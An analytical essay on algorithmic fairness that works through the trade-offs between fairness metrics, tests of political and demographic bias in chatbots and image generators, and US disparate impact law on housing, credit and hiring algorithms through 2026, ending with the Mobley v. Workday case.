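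Equality of opportunity and predictive parity are also compatible, but the false positive rates must differ. If the lender approved 80 percent of reliable applicants in each group, with 80 percent precision, it would approve 40 percent of orange defaulters and 20 percent of blue ones. That difference may be tolerable for loans, but ProPublica objected to the same kind of difference in sentencing, where a false positive can mean prison.

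Equalized odds and statistical parity can hold together only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, meaning the model approves defaulters as readily as people who would repay. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and describes the result as random selection. When base rates differ, the three metrics cannot all hold at once, and even a perfect predictor fails statistical parity.

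### Scores and cut-offs

A calibrated score can lose predictive parity once someone applies a cut-off. Garg and colleagues show this with 100 people in each group and three possible scores. The number who would repay is in brackets.

| Score | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40 (16) | 40 (16) |
| 0.50 | 20 (10) | 40 (20) |
| 0.75 | 40 (30) | 20 (15) |

The score is calibrated because borrowers with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups (40, 50 or 75 percent, depending on the score). A cut-off of 0.49 approves 60 people from each group, which satisfies statistical parity. But 40 of the 60 approved orange borrowers repay, compared with 35 of the 60 approved blue borrowers, so precision is 67 percent for the orange group and 58 percent for the blue group. The Blue group's precision is lower because more of its approved borrowers have the lower of the two passing scores.

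Raising the cut-off to 0.55 reverses both results. Precision is now 75 percent in each group, but the lender approves 40 orange applicants and only 20 blue ones. Anyone who audits the score without checking the lender's cut-off will miss this.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the loan example, we know whether each rejected applicant would have repaid. A real lender would see outcomes only for the 48 approved applicants, of whom 36 repaid. Of the 52 rejected applicants, 24 would have repaid and 28 would not, but the lender could not tell which, so it could calculate precision but not the true positive rate. Garg and colleagues conclude that predictive parity is easier to check in practice.

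They are right, but ease of checking is a poor reason to call a metric fair. At the 2020 Brookings event, Villasenor suggested that auditors could feed inputs into a program and compare the outputs across groups. The problem also limits this approach, because outputs alone are enough to test statistical parity, but every other metric on the list also requires the true outcomes.

Recorded outcomes can be misleading too. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests, not offences. Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes research in which giving common algorithms a defendant's ZIP code made them better at predicting rearrest but worse at predicting reoffending, because policing differs between neighbourhoods. A similar problem arises in hiring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who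 rebalanced hiring data to give the groups equal base rates. Traditional metrics then appeared to show parity, but audit-study data still showed a gap of about 10 percent.

### Choosing between metrics

The algebra shows that a choice is necessary, but not which choice to make. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues for looking at errors. She says predictive parity helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge then does. Her preferred measure is the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly flagged about 1.5 Black defendants for each one it wrongly cleared, compared with about 0.8 for white defendants.

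Hellman treats such a gap as a reason to suspect unfairness, perhaps from biased data or an earlier injustice, but not as unfairness in itself. This caution is necessary because different base rates can produce such a gap even when the data are accurate and the same cut-off applies to everyone.

Others defend equal predictive value. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, calls it the only test of whether a procedure discriminates, and treats the distribution of benefits as a separate question of justice. The usual reason, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, is that a score should mean the same thing for every group.

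*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that every person belongs to many groups at once. The higher-risk label in COMPAS, for example, meant roughly the same for Black and white defendants, but ProPublica estimated that 61 percent of men labeled high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48 percent of women. A score that is roughly calibrated by race can therefore still lead a judge to overestimate a woman's risk.

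Hellman's main remedy is greater accuracy, and Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give it mathematical support. They study scores that are right on average across the whole population, for outcomes that either happen or don't. For these, a weighted sum of two kinds of unfairness equals

(mean squared error) × [P(G=1 | y=1) − P(G=1 | y=0)].

The two kinds are miscalibration within groups and a difference in average scores between groups among people with the same outcome. The bracket measures how unevenly the groups are spread across the two outcomes. Halving the squared error halves the total, but making the model less accurate to fix one metric increases it.

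The three-score example follows this rule once the lowest score is changed to 0.4 to match the actual repayment rate. Calibration is then perfect, so all the unfairness appears in the average scores, which are 0.61 for orange applicants who would repay and 0.54 for blue ones. However, unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other in this identity, so a small total does not guarantee that either group is well treated.

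Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a longer list of metrics cannot settle whether a model is biased. If the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass every test on a finite list and still fail another one. The proof is sound, but they count any average difference between the groups as a possible violation, including differences that nobody would think unjust. The result is a good argument against certifying models as fair, but a weaker one against using two or three metrics chosen for a reason.

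Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop the assumption that base rates are fixed. In their model, people decide how to behave partly in response to the consequences of a classification. An institution first equalizes error rates, then adjusts the penalties or rewards until both groups behave alike. Equalized odds and predictive parity can then both hold. But two people with the same classification may face different penalties because of their group, which in criminal sentencing would look very much like disparate treatment.

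Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, thinks the debate is too narrow, because the metrics apply to one decision at a time and leave out what caused the groups to differ. He imagines a perfectly accurate risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial. It would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity, but it would also lead courts to jail a larger share of Black defendants, because discrimination has left Black Americans in conditions that raise the risk of crime. Green would reduce those disparities at their source and make the decision itself less harmful, for instance by relying less on pretrial detention.

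This is the most serious objection to using metrics to guide policy, and a better formula cannot answer it. But metrics are still useful, because a court that has to choose between two tools next month needs to know which one wrongly flags more people, and Green's reforms would take much longer. Garg and colleagues claim only to help people choose a metric that suits their purpose.

### Political bias in chatbots

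All the metrics except statistical parity compare predictions with what happened. When a chatbot gives an opinion on taxes, there is no later event to check it against, so researchers have to measure bias in other ways.

In Brookings' *The politics of AI*, Villasenor and Jeremy Baum, a UCLA student, reported tests of ChatGPT from mid-April 2023. They told it to consider only facts and to answer only "Support" or "Not support", depending on whether the facts supported a statement. They then gave it each statement and its opposite in separate chats, three times each, using both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

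ChatGPT gave consistent, left-leaning answers on five of the listed issues. It supported the claims that undocumented immigrants benefit American society, that abortion access should be a woman's right, and that single-payer healthcare, a ban on semi-automatic weapons and higher taxes on high earners would be beneficial. It rejected the opposite of each claim.

On other issues, ChatGPT answered "Not support" to both a claim and its opposite. These issues included whether a universal basic income is good policy, intervening abroad to promote democracy, and "stand your ground" gun laws. GPT-3.5 said that the SAT, a college admissions test, is racially discriminatory, while GPT-4 rejected both that claim and its opposite. GPT-4 also changed its answer between attempts on whether prosecutors should pursue low-level offences such as shoplifting.

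Baum and Villasenor call the double rejections contradictory, which seems too harsh. The instruction asked whether facts support a statement, and someone could reasonably hold that the facts do not establish whether a basic income would be good or bad policy. On that reading, answering "Not support" both times is careful, and the confident answers are the problem, since no fact shows whether abortion "should" be a right.

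A forced answer also removes the qualifications that a chatbot would normally give. The article lists examples rather than a random sample of issues, so it cannot be used to estimate how often ChatGPT leaned left overall. Still, testing each statement in both directions was a good precaution, because a program that tended to agree would have supported both versions, and someone who saw only one answer could have mistaken it for a settled view.

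Baum and Villasenor suggest that political bias in chatbots comes from biased training text and, perhaps more importantly, from the human raters whose feedback shapes a model's answers. Their test could not separate the two causes. They want companies to be open about how they choose raters, and they say that the First Amendment prevents the government from regulating such bias.

In 2025, other researchers ran a larger test for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* They gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked each chatbot for its preferences rather than what the facts support, repeated each question three times, and pressed it up to five times if it refused to choose.

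Most mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered. Grok, from Elon Musk's company, had moved right on the Political Compass Test since earlier research, but it scored as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, scored firmly on the right, but its answers varied on 42.5 percent of the questions. Truth Social's chatbot cited conservative outlets but scored left of centre. Google's Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version.

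Grok shifted clearly to the right on one quiz but scored on the left on the other, which is a reason to be cautious about the method. Refusals are another difficulty, because a chatbot that won't answer the questions can't be scored, and its refusal is little guide to how it would summarize a tax bill for a user. The researchers acknowledge that quizzes oversimplify political beliefs and miss long conversations. They call for a shared standard that outsiders can use, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests are too opaque to check.

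### Images of success

Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024. The system uses a language model to expand a short request into a detailed description, then draws the picture. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the description began with "a diverse group", but slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed a range of skin tones. When they asked for just "rich people", the description did not mention diversity and the images generally showed little.

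The request "a successful person" produced 20 images, all of people who appeared to be young white men. If the system had drawn men and women equally often, the chance of getting 20 men in a row would have been about one in a million. The detailed descriptions did not mention sex, age or ethnicity, so Baum and Villasenor could trace those stereotypes to the drawing stage. In few of the other systems Villasenor has written about can the source of bias be identified so clearly.

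A blanket instruction to add diversity can overcorrect. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google paused its generation of images of people. Baum and Villasenor want pictures of successful people to vary widely, but street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo to reflect who lives there. These examples are sensible, but Baum and Villasenor give no rule for harder cases. Images of "rich people" could match the demographics of the whole population or of the people who are actually rich. These targets differ because some groups have a larger share of rich people, just as statistical parity conflicts with accuracy when base rates differ.

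## Housing algorithms and disparate impact law, 2019 to 2026

A fairness metric can show that software treats two groups differently, but not whether the difference is unlawful. In housing, that depends mainly on the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) writes the Act's regulations. Between 2019 and 2026, HUD proposed changing its disparate impact rules three times, and Villasenor and Foggo criticized the first proposal.

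### How a disparate impact claim works

The plaintiff first shows that a policy disproportionately harms a protected group. Suppose a lender's software approves 60 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.5. These rates would also fail statistical parity. In employment, a federal guideline from 1978 treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so the lower rate would have to reach 48 percent to pass. Housing law has no such fixed threshold.

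The number of applicants matters as well as the ratio. If each group had only ten applicants and the lender approved nine people at random, the white group would receive six or more of the approvals almost one time in five. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, chance would not plausibly explain the difference.

The defendant must then justify the policy. The lender might show that its software predicts defaults and that it needs those predictions to limit its losses. It can still lose if a less discriminatory policy would achieve the same goal. Nixon Peabody's *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that courts differ on whether the plaintiff must prove that such an alternative exists. If another model predicted defaults equally well and approved 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, the lender would struggle to defend its current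 software.

This last step is practical for software because a developer can train many models of similar accuracy and compare their approval rates, though a rejected applicant would need the lender's data to do the same.

Courts allowed disparate impact claims long before HUD issued a rule on them in 2013. According to HUD (2023), every federal appeals court that had considered the question by then had allowed them. The 2013 rule set out the three steps, and insurers challenged it. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate impact claims. A nonprofit group had argued in that case that Texas gave too many tax credits to low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs.

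The majority also set limits, saying that a statistical gap alone was not enough and calling for "robust causality" between the policy and the gap. The nonprofit group won on the legal principle, but in 2016 the trial court dismissed its case.

### The 2020 housing rule

In August 2019 HUD proposed a replacement for its 2013 rule. It was the first federal regulation to deal directly with algorithms and disparate impact, according to reporting quoted in Planetizen's *Trump Administration Launches Long-Promised Challenge to Fair Housing Law* (2019). A company could have defended its model in any of three ways:

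- by showing that the inputs were not close proxies for protected characteristics and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk;
- by showing that a recognized third party had built the model and that the company was using it as intended;
- by having a neutral expert validate it.

The first defence would have protected poorly against the proxies that Villasenor described in 2019, because several inputs that each reveal little about race can reveal a good deal in combination. The second would have let a lender avoid liability by buying its software from an established vendor. *All Data Is Not Credit Data*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, argued that the proposal effectively let lenders escape liability for disparate impact caused by algorithms.

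HUD said the change would make its rule reflect the limits the Supreme Court had set in 2015, and argued that models can extend credit to people whom older methods overlook. Industry wanted a predictable test, and CDIA, the trade association for credit bureaus and other data companies, welcomed a uniform standard in *HUD Issues Final Rule on Disparate Impact* (2020). Under that standard, a plaintiff would ultimately have to show that a less discriminatory alternative could match a scoring model's predictive ability.

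After receiving more than 45,000 comments, HUD dropped the three defences from its final rule of September 2020. New America's *HUD's New Rule Paves the Way for Rampant Algorithmic Discrimination* objected that HUD had replaced them with another defence, for practices intended to predict an outcome. A lender might have used this defence by showing that approved Black borrowers defaulted at least as often as approved white borrowers, which would suggest that its standard for Black applicants was not too strict.

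Repayment rates among approved borrowers are an unreliable guide to which group a lender favored. Suppose a lender requires a 60 percent chance of repayment from white applicants and a 70 percent chance from Black applicants. Most approved white borrowers are far above their cut-off, and the group's repayment rate is 90 percent. Most approved Black borrowers are just above theirs, and the group's repayment rate is 75 percent. The lower rate makes the lender appear lenient with Black applicants, although the lender held them to a stricter standard.

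The rule never took effect. The Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and Housing Works sued, and a federal judge blocked it in October 2020. In January 2021 President Biden ordered HUD to examine the rule's effects. That June, HUD (2021) proposed to restore the 2013 rule, and it restored the rule in March 2023.

### Foggo and Villasenor's objections

Foggo and Villasenor (2021) criticized the rule in *Algorithms, Housing Discrimination, and the New Disparate Impact Rule* while its future was still undecided, and summarized their case in Brookings' *Algorithms and housing discrimination*. Their main objection was that the rule required plaintiffs to plead, at the start of a lawsuit, facts showing a "robust causal link" between a policy and the harm to a protected group. When the policy is an algorithm, those facts may be inside proprietary software, which plaintiffs can examine only after a judge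 lets the case go ahead. A rejected tenant, unlike a criminal defendant, generally cannot invoke due process to examine the software sooner.

Foggo and Villasenor also objected to a defence for policies that were "reasonably necessary to comply with a third-party requirement". Companies build many housing algorithms partly around such requirements, so they expected the defence to work as an "it's not my fault" excuse.

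The objection about timing is the stronger of the two. The rule's examples of third-party requirements were mostly binding legal and government ones, and a lender has a fair complaint if it is sued for doing what a regulator requires. But the list was open-ended, so a company might have argued that the terms of a private investor who buys its loans also counted.

HUD could fairly reply that it took the demand for robust causality from the Supreme Court. Restoring the 2013 rule did not remove the difficulty, because a judge can still apply the Court's requirement and dismiss a claim that does not connect a gap to a particular policy. But the Court did not say how much a plaintiff must know about an algorithm's internal workings. A judge could let a claim proceed if it alleged that a named screening program made the decisions and that approval rates differed sharply, then consider how the program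 caused the gap after both sides had seen the evidence.

Foggo and Villasenor accept that any rule must discourage speculative lawsuits. They ask for a balanced approach that does not require information plaintiffs cannot yet have, but they do not say in their commentary what plaintiffs should have to plead instead. Approval rates by race would be an obvious choice, but these are often unavailable because landlords, unlike US mortgage lenders, generally do not report data on applicants' race.

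### Correcting a biased model

A company that corrects a disparate impact may commit disparate treatment in the process. The lender in the first example could equalize its approval rates by accepting lower scores from Black applicants, but two applicants with the same score could then get different decisions because of their race.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The Court held this was unlawful unless the city had strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it also said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

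A software developer can build several models that ignore race, use racial data only to compare their results, and choose the least discriminatory of those that predict well. Because every applicant then faces the same rule, this is much easier to defend than separate cut-offs for each race, although the developer has still chosen the rule partly for its racial effects.

In a footnote to their 2020 sentencing article, Villasenor and Foggo allow for correction that takes race into account in some cases. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang were more worried, warning in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts would probably treat many technical methods for making algorithms fair as affirmative action, and that the Constitution might forbid government bodies to use them. They saw a safer legal basis in cases on government contracts, which allow a public body to use race to remedy discrimination it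 was responsible for. The correction would then have to match the harm the body had caused, which is hard to measure. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina makes their warning more pressing.

Thomas Nachbar, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) that existing discrimination law answers most of these questions. He says that different legal requirements apply to abandoning an old process and adopting a new one, so an employer may have more freedom to drop a biased model than to replace it with one that gives points for race. This distinction is useful to a company replacing one product with another, but it is harder to apply to a model that is retrained every week, because each update both abandons an old process and adopts a new one.

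### For and against disparate impact liability

Supporters say the doctrine reaches discrimination that nobody can prove was intentional. California Civil Rights Department (2026) adds that many neutral practices, such as lending practices, occupancy limits and the use of criminal records, perpetuate a biased housing system even when no one means harm. The Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Comment on NPRM Rescinding HUD Disparate Impact Rule* cites algorithms that steered housing advertisements disproportionately towards white people. The argument is stronger for software, because a model has no motive for a court to discover and its developer may not have known about the disparity.

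Opponents say the doctrine punishes people for unequal outcomes they did not cause, and that fear of lawsuits pushes them towards quotas. They can also point to claims that seem perverse. In his dissent in the 2015 case, Justice Samuel Alito described landlords who used the Fair Housing Act to challenge St. Paul's enforcement of its housing code, including its rules against rodents. The landlords argued that the cost of compliance would reduce the supply of homes for minority tenants.

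The worry about quotas is serious, and the five justices in the majority shared it. But the doctrine does not require equal outcomes, since a lender can keep a well-founded model unless a less discriminatory one would serve the same purpose. That last test is crucial because companies have a reason to balance their results by race if courts accept alternatives that predict noticeably worse, while a plaintiff without access to the company's data will almost never win if the alternative must predict exactly as well.

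### Federal changes since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) quotes the order's principle that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". An executive order can change how agencies spend their time and which regulations they try to repeal, but it cannot amend a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision.

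Its effect therefore differs from one area to another. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Even if it removes the regulations, the 2015 decision will still allow tenants and borrowers to sue.

Credit law changed more. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July.

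The bureau relies on the wording of the Act. Winthrop & Weinstine explains in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* that the Act lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other statutes. The National Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Congress, courts and regulators had taken the opposite view for 50 years. The bureau's argument is reasonable, since the Supreme Court relied on such language when it interpreted the Fair Housing Act. But courts will decide for themselves, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* whether they will agree.

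Mortgage lenders still face claims under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will most affect credit cards, personal loans and most car loans, and says that state laws remain in force.

The change went furthest in programmes that receive federal money. Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, disparate impact liability came from agency regulations, which private plaintiffs have not been able to sue to enforce since 2001. An agency that repeals its regulation therefore removes almost all of the federal claim. The Justice Department repealed its regulation in December 2025, and the Transportation Department followed in June 2026. In July, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (Ma, 2026) reported that the Education Department would no longer treat school policies that disproportionately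 harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination was intentional.

In employment, by contrast, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so workers can still sue for disparate impact whatever the agencies do.

The right to sue is nevertheless less effective without agency enforcement, particularly when the policy is an algorithm. Private plaintiffs must persuade a judge that they have a case before they can obtain a lender's model and its records, which is the problem Foggo and Villasenor described. Bank examiners can ask for this material without going to court first.

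### The states

State attorneys general can fill part of the gap, because they have investigative powers too. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that its model penalized Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at their colleges. Smith reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (September 2026) that 14 attorneys general had said they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections.

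States and the federal government are also in conflict over enforcement. Sixteen Democratic attorneys general sued HUD in March 2026 over guidance on state housing agencies' work. America's Credit Unions' *States Sue HUD Over Fair Housing Enforcement* explains that the guidance may reduce federal support for disparate impact cases even where state law allows them. Supporters of the guidance say it merely focuses resources on intentional discrimination.

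A second executive order, signed in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funds. It singled out Colorado's AI Act of 2024 on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. This concern has some basis, because equal approval rates can require less accurate predictions when base rates differ. But it doesn't describe ordinary disparate impact law well, since that law lets a company defend an accurate model. The order does not cancel any state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

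Colorado's Act never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the law covers software that materially influences decisions about housing, lending, jobs and several other services. Companies must tell people that they use such software and, after an unfavourable decision, describe its role in plain language. People can ask companies to correct factual errors in data about them, but not to change scores or predictions.

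These rights would help someone whose file contains another person's eviction. They do much less for someone harmed by an accurate input that acts as a proxy for race, because an explanation given to one person does not include approval rates for the group.

How firmly Colorado will enforce the law is also uncertain. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, enforcement was on hold in October after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier Act. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses had only the attorney general's word that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". That focus would leave out most algorithmic bias, which is rarely intentional. The Chamber also wanted businesses to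 have at least twelve months to comply.

California's rules, which take effect on the same day, apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making, so a system can fall outside them if a human reviewer has real authority over the decision. Colorado's law also covers software that only assists a person.

Other laws focus on employment. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has not allowed employers to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City requires bias audits that compare selection rates, much as the four-fifths calculation does, but a state audit in December 2025 found serious weaknesses in the city's enforcement.

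### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of existing law is a hiring case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was often rejected within minutes. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let him argue that Workday was liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. Mobley got that far without seeing the algorithms, which shows that a judge can let such a case proceed on limited information.

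In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss several more claims. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that one concerns gaps in employment history, which the plaintiffs say act as a proxy for disability. Workday replied that its technology looks only at job qualifications and not at protected traits, which answers an accusation of disparate treatment but doesn't address the claim about proxies.

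More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says in its filings there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Workday also argues that employers configure the features themselves and make the decisions, so a court would have to examine each job separately.

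Workday adds that applicants reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A useful comparison would give rejection rates by age at both kinds of employer. But Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages.

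Foggo and Villasenor wanted plaintiffs to get access to the evidence before having to explain how an algorithm caused harm. If Workday is right about the data, that access may not be enough, because the records may not show who belongs to the protected group. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.
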